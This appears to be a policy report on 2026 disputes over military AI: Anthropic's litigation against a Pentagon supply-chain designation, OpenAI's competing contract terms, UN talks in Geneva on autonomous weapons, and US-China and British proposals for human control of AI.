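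On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The government's position is hard to accept, given that the majority interpreted "any person" to include a domestic company with no hostile motive.

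There was no public sign of a decision by early December. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse expects one because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The § 4713 designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises military contractors to treat it as binding. Its practical reach is uncertain. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban in April, it referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial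 harm to a single private company" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### Who should set the limits?

Americans can vote out a president and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither chose Anthropic's executives, which is a good reason for elected governments to decide how the armed forces may use lawful force. If ten suppliers each wrote their own restrictions, an officer planning an operation might have to check ten policies, and could discover during the operation that a model would not perform a task. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

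Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Nobody should have to make that call while a missile is approaching. In the order, Lin describes the same exchange as an offer to allow exceptions and finds no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

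The Pentagon's argument depends on the law already setting adequate limits. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Its lawyers also usually decide whether a planned use is lawful, often in secret. In practice, "any lawful use" may therefore mean any use those lawyers approve.

Anthropic's case is easiest to defend on autonomous weapons. A manufacturer that knows its product fails in certain conditions may decline to sell it for use in them, and many people would blame the manufacturer for selling it anyway. The government contractor defence also gives suppliers a reason to warn the military about such failures.

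The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic should warn buyers about unreliable uses and let them decide, instead of prohibiting those uses. The Pentagon tests the models itself, and a commander might reasonably prefer an unreliable defence to none. These are reasons to switch suppliers, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with and Lin's ruling still allows. The Pentagon had a strong case for ending the contract, but a much weaker one for stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

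The reliability argument will also weaken as models improve. If a future Claude made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic would need another reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. Its objection to mass surveillance does not depend on how well the model works, since a more capable model would make surveillance easier. But that objection is a political view about what the law should allow, and Congress has a better claim than a company to decide that.

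### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. OpenAI said at the time that its contract allowed all lawful purposes but barred the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI also kept control of some technical safeguards and soon added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

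The clause on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may prohibit very little beyond what the Pentagon's rules already forbid, and what it prohibits could change if those rules do. The wording on surveillance looks closer to what Anthropic wanted, but a ban on deliberate surveillance might not cover information about Americans that a model collects while looking for something else.

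In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won business at his company's expense, and outsiders cannot judge the safeguards without seeing how they work on classified systems. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What a contract can and cannot do

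A supplier can add a limit to a contract in weeks, while a treaty or a statute may take years. Anthropic's two prohibitions applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude before Congress had enacted anything similar, and for some time the two organizations worked together productively under them. Because Anthropic sued, anyone can now read Michael's memorandum and much of the correspondence behind it, which the Pentagon might have preferred to keep private.

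Enforcement is much harder. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a contractor. When one of its executives asked about an operation, the Pentagon cited the question as evidence that the company was dangerous. The SEC could demand Knight Capital's records after the firm's router failed, but a supplier has no comparable power over its customer. A bystander harmed by the military usually cannot enforce the military's contract with its supplier either.

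A contract also covers only the uses it describes. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was in force when American missiles hit the school in Minab. Because people approved every target, the ban would not have prevented the strike even if Claude had helped choose the target. A clause requiring a recent image of each target before a strike would have been more useful there, though Anthropic could not have checked whether anyone obeyed it.

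A supplier's refusal has the most effect when the buyer has no alternative. The Pentagon had several, so Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons but could not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' AI in them. If Anthropic's main competitors had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate. But the public would then have had good reason to worry about a few companies jointly dictating terms to an elected government.

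The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes any such refusal riskier. A supplier that expects to lose half its military revenue if it objects may keep its doubts about reliability to itself, and the Pentagon would then lose warnings it needs. Congress could help by protecting suppliers that disclose what their products cannot safely do. It could also write the two limits into law, so that a contract for "any lawful use" would include them whichever company supplied the model.

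## International negotiations on autonomous weapons and military AI

Anthropic's contract could limit only how the Pentagon used Claude, whereas a treaty could set limits for every weapon and supplier in the countries that joined it. Governments have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. After negotiating overnight, they agreed on 21 November 2026 to work on the subject for two more years, but did not agree that the result would be legally binding.

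### The consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Most of its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties last added a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left after a war.

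Decisions require consensus, so one state can stop a proposal that the other 127 support. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one of the organisation's deputy directors accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. The rule's defenders reply that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. At a preparatory meeting in September, Singapore made the related point that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and using these weapons, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

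In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, nine abstained and five voted against. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. A similar resolution in December 2024 received 166 votes in favour, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it. Support has barely changed since then, but the United States and Israel have joined the opponents.

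### What the experts had agreed

In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts were to agree on the contents first and leave open whether the instrument would become law. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

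The experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, after long failing to do so. They confirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that complying with it requires control and human judgement. They listed ways to reduce risk and stated that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the result "monumental". The US delegation praised it too, especially the description and the paragraphs on human judgement.

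Many other delegations were disappointed with what the experts had dropped to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that every earlier draft had called for weapons to be reliable and predictable and for their use to be traceable, but the final text did not. Norway regretted that the text did not require a person to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted that it left out legal reviews of weapons after modification.

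The rules on modifications and traceability were some of the most practical parts of the draft. The modifications rule would require a new legal review if an update let a drone pick another target after losing its first. If the drone then hit a civilian van, the traceability rule would give investigators a record of why it selected that vehicle. The agreed text affirms that people remain accountable, but holding anyone to account is hard without such a record.

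### Five days in Geneva

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference, which meets every five years and opened on 16 November. Governments had to decide what to do with it, and they had several incompatible plans:

| Plan | Time allowed | Task | Legal status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | One year | Negotiate a protocol | Binding |
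| The conference's chair | Two years | Negotiate a protocol | Binding |
| United States | Five years | Continue the experts' work | Non-binding |
| Draft from the final night | Not reported | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly codifies existing law | Not reported |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | Two years | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus | Left open |

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarised the working paper of 4 November that contained the American plan. Reuters reported the chair's proposal, according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. The draft on the framework protocol, which AFP saw, would also have let states develop further rules "where appropriate" (HeadTopics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

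For much of the week, the delegates could not formally discuss any of these plans. On the first morning Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda, so the chair, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, had to move the discussion behind closed doors. Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks (The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*). On the Thursday it demanded changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons (HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*). On the last night the delegates also had to give up their hall to technicians preparing the opening ceremony of the world chess championship match.

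Russia's tactics probably took up several days of the conference, but they also benefited other governments that preferred voluntary rules, which did not have to object in public while Russia was doing so. One diplomat told AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. ZDFheute's *Verbot von Killerrobotern* reports that the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said some people were hiding behind Russia. It also lists the US, Israel, Belarus and Britain among the states with reservations about a binding treaty.

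Thöni later explained that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "elaboration". A group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who founded a group that campaigns on international law, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

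The change of verb matters less than the two reactions suggest. The experts are negotiating, whatever the mandate calls it, because they draft the text line by line and any government can object to any line. Even under the chair's stronger proposal, Russia or the US could have refused to adopt the finished protocol in 2028. But opponents would have had to explain at every session why they were obstructing the agreed aim of a binding protocol, whereas under the new mandate they can argue that the aim is still undecided. The US did not get its five years, but it avoided a commitment to binding rules.

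### Where France and Germany stood

Press accounts of the conference disagree on whether France and Germany, two of Europe's main military powers, supported binding rules. The Guardian listed both among the states that resisted a binding law, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of its report. NPR listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

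The two governments' own statements fit neither account exactly. In 2025 both supported a joint working paper, published by the United Nations (2025), whose sponsors were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations". At the September meeting, France said the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work with others on one everyone could accept. Germany said only that it looked forward to discussing the mandate and wanted "a meaningful instrument".

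After the conference, the German foreign ministry told the technology site heise that Germany was willing to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus, but did not rule out supporting a different mandate (HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*). France tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures, according to AFP. Both governments therefore favoured negotiations and could accept a treaty, but neither insisted on one. Under a consensus rule, governments willing to settle for less have little influence over opponents that refuse to compromise.

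### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and set conditions for using the others. The ICRC would prohibit those that directly target people and those that behave unpredictably. It would limit the others' targets, how long and over what area they operate, and their use near civilians. Laurent Gisel, a senior ICRC lawyer, told Le Monde that some autonomous weapons comply with the law, such as warships' missile defences, which have operated by themselves for decades, far from civilians (Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*).

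Applied to weapons and software already described, the proposal would work roughly like this:

| System | Likely treatment under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, firing at missiles | Allowed with restrictions |
| Drone that searches ten square kilometres for rocket lorries for two hours | Allowed if the area, time and risk to civilians are acceptable |
| Drone that attacks any soldier it recognises | Banned, because it targets people |
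| Drone that learns new kinds of target during its mission | Probably banned, because its user cannot predict what it will attack |
| Lavender or Maven recommending a target to an officer | Not covered |

The ban on targeting people is the more disputed of the two. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and an army short of troops might want an autonomous gun to guard a trench. The ban would also, awkwardly, let a drone destroy a lorry with the driver inside but not attack him after he jumped out.

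The ICRC's practical argument is that a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target, and software may be unable to recognise either condition, whereas a rocket lorry remains a military target. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds also objects on moral grounds, calling algorithms making life-and-death decisions, however well they work, "a moral red line that we cannot cross" (KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026)). The practical argument will weaken if software learns to recognise surrender better than frightened soldiers do. The moral argument doesn't depend on how well the software performs, but it will persuade only people who already think that being killed by a machine's decision is worse than being killed by a person's.

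France and Germany also support a two-part approach, but their proposed ban is much narrower. The German foreign ministry says it would cover fully autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban worded this way might prohibit almost nothing that anyone plans to buy. Even the drone hunting for rocket lorries has a commander who chose the type of target, the place and the time.

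### The American case against a treaty

The US argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. According to its working paper, nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury, and autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. The US also argues that states could adopt voluntary rules sooner than a treaty and update them more easily as the technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratify it and those that do not.

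The first argument is partly right, since the duties to distinguish, verify and cancel apply whether a person or a program selects the target. But those duties do not specify how reliable an engineer must make a drone, or how long a commander may let it search unsupervised. The ICRC criticized the experts' report on these grounds, since it mostly restates general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who build and use the weapons. The US partly conceded the point in September, when it listed how existing rules apply among the issues that needed more time.

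Speed is a weaker argument for non-binding rules. The experts needed three years to agree on non-binding elements, and the US then asked for another five years to develop a non-binding instrument. A treaty can also leave technical details to an annex that its parties update regularly.

The worry about separate legal regimes applies to every arms treaty. In reply, Banner and Backbone uses the 1997 landmine ban to suggest that a treaty can influence states that stay out. States negotiated the ban outside the CCW, and the US never joined it, but over time the US stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile. The example has become less reassuring since 2025, when Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they feared Russia. A prohibition on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure.

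The newsletter found no testing data in the press coverage to support the claim that autonomy protects civilians. The US could strengthen its case by publishing such data. It has already proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons.

The US raised a better objection in 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it feared that a treaty would restrict useful weapons in the countries that complied, but would not address the danger of faulty algorithms in other military software. Later events fit the second concern. People formally approved the targets in Gaza and Minab, so even a perfect treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied.

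### Why the talks miss decision support

Software that recommends a target to an officer falls outside the Geneva mandate, no matter how quickly the officer approves it. HeadTopics notes that the elements agreed in September do not cover the use of AI to select targets, as in Gaza.

This gap could widen if the talks succeed. If a treaty banned drones that select soldiers as targets by themselves, a manufacturer could add a screen on which an operator approves each target, and sell the drone as decision support. If the operator had five seconds per target, the army would comply with the treaty's wording but change very little. Thomas Küchenmeister, who speaks for the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Germany, told ZDFheute that there is hardly any human control left when soldiers have only seconds to check whether an AI's suggestion is lawful.

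There are reasons to negotiate on autonomous weapons separately from other military AI. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) regulates weapons, and a database or ranking program is not obviously a weapon. Governments that cannot agree on rules for drones are unlikely to negotiate over their intelligence software. The software also has many harmless uses, such as planning supplies, so its purpose matters more than its design.

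Campaigners have begun to address these tools, though they have given them less attention than autonomous weapons. In 2024 Human Rights Watch examined the digital tools Israel was using in Gaza and concluded that they appeared to rely on faulty data and crude approximations, in ways that could breach the existing rules on distinction and precautions. Judging the tools against existing rules requires no new treaty, but it does require evidence about how they work, which armed forces keep secret.

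Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, asks states to regulate the "target profile", the pattern of sensor data that triggers an autonomous weapon's attack. Lavender reportedly used something similar, a pattern of phone use and contacts that raised a person's rating. A rule could require armed forces to write down each such pattern and measure how often it describes a civilian, and it could forbid some patterns altogether. It could cover software that only recommends targets as well as software that fires, so lawyers would not have to decide whether a program that ranks people is a weapon.

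### The General Assembly and the voluntary route

The UN General Assembly has a second, broader process. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. A follow-up resolution a year later arranged informal discussions in Geneva during 2026. This process covers decision support, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and nobody has a mandate to draft rules.

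The Assembly could also take over the work on autonomous weapons, because it decides by majority. After the November conference, the ICRC urged states to find a way to act on the 163 votes. India, South Korea and South Africa had warned beforehand against splitting the work and wanted to keep it within the CCW, and Russia had called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. Panama pointed to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a special conference on a new protocol. That would get round a blocked agenda, but the conference would probably still work by consensus, so states might still be able to block a decision.

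Voluntary commitments cover decision support most directly. In February 2023 the US presented a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague. It applies to decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to train users to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias, to test systems for their intended use, and to have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences. Some of these commitments resemble provisions of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not.

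The declaration's undertaking on automation bias covers what reportedly went wrong before the Minab strike, when staff relied on Maven to warn them about old records. The US had written the declaration. No outside body checks whether states do what they endorsed, and a state that fails to do so owes nothing to anyone under the declaration.

The Hague summit was the first in a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The US and China both endorsed the summit's closing call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the US but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed principles on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing, and neither the US nor China did so.

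This decline weakens the American argument for voluntary rules. States can adopt such rules quickly, but a new government can abandon them as quickly. The US declined to endorse the principles nine months before it recommended a non-binding instrument in Geneva. There may have been specific objections to the text, but if the two leading military AI powers will not endorse even non-binding principles, a treaty's binding status cannot be their only concern.

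### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and China also hold direct talks, which are not subject to the consensus rule or tied to the large summits. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents ("U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", Axios, September 2026). The channel could help if, for example, one side's underwater drone kept going after a warning shot and the other side needed to know whether anyone had ordered it to.

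The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, in the same week as the Geneva conference. The public record of their meeting is mostly remarks. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that does not mention weapons.

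The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the strongest claim, saying the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (November 2026), in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In 2024, by contrast, both governments included Biden and Xi's agreement on nuclear weapons in their written accounts.

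Taken literally, Bessent's version would be stricter than American policy, which lets a commander activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. But it could also mean much less, since even the officer who approved the school in Minab as a target was involved in a military decision made with AI. Without a text, nobody can tell which meaning the presidents had in mind, or whether they had the same one. Antena 3 reports that at Geneva that week, the Americans mentioned the two leaders' discussion of human control over autonomous weapons but declined to support a binding treaty.

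### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI".

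The proposed compact is mainly about advanced AI in general, and it is unclear from the announced aims whether it would apply to armed forces. Governments often exempt defence from such rules, as the EU did in its AI Act. If the compact covered armed forces, its provisions on incidents and independent checks would address two weaknesses of the Geneva talks, which have produced no duty to report failures and no body to investigate them. For example, an armed force that had to disclose a strike like the one on Minab could not keep its inquiry private until after an election.

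The G20 includes the US, China and Russia and also works by consensus, so Britain will meet much the same opposition as Thöni did. Britain's own position may not help, because ten days before Burnham's speech it was among the states with reservations about a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A government can reasonably want flexibility for its own drones and firm limits on self-improving AI, but other governments may ask why Britain treated human control as a principle in Burnham's Manchester speech but as an open question in Geneva.
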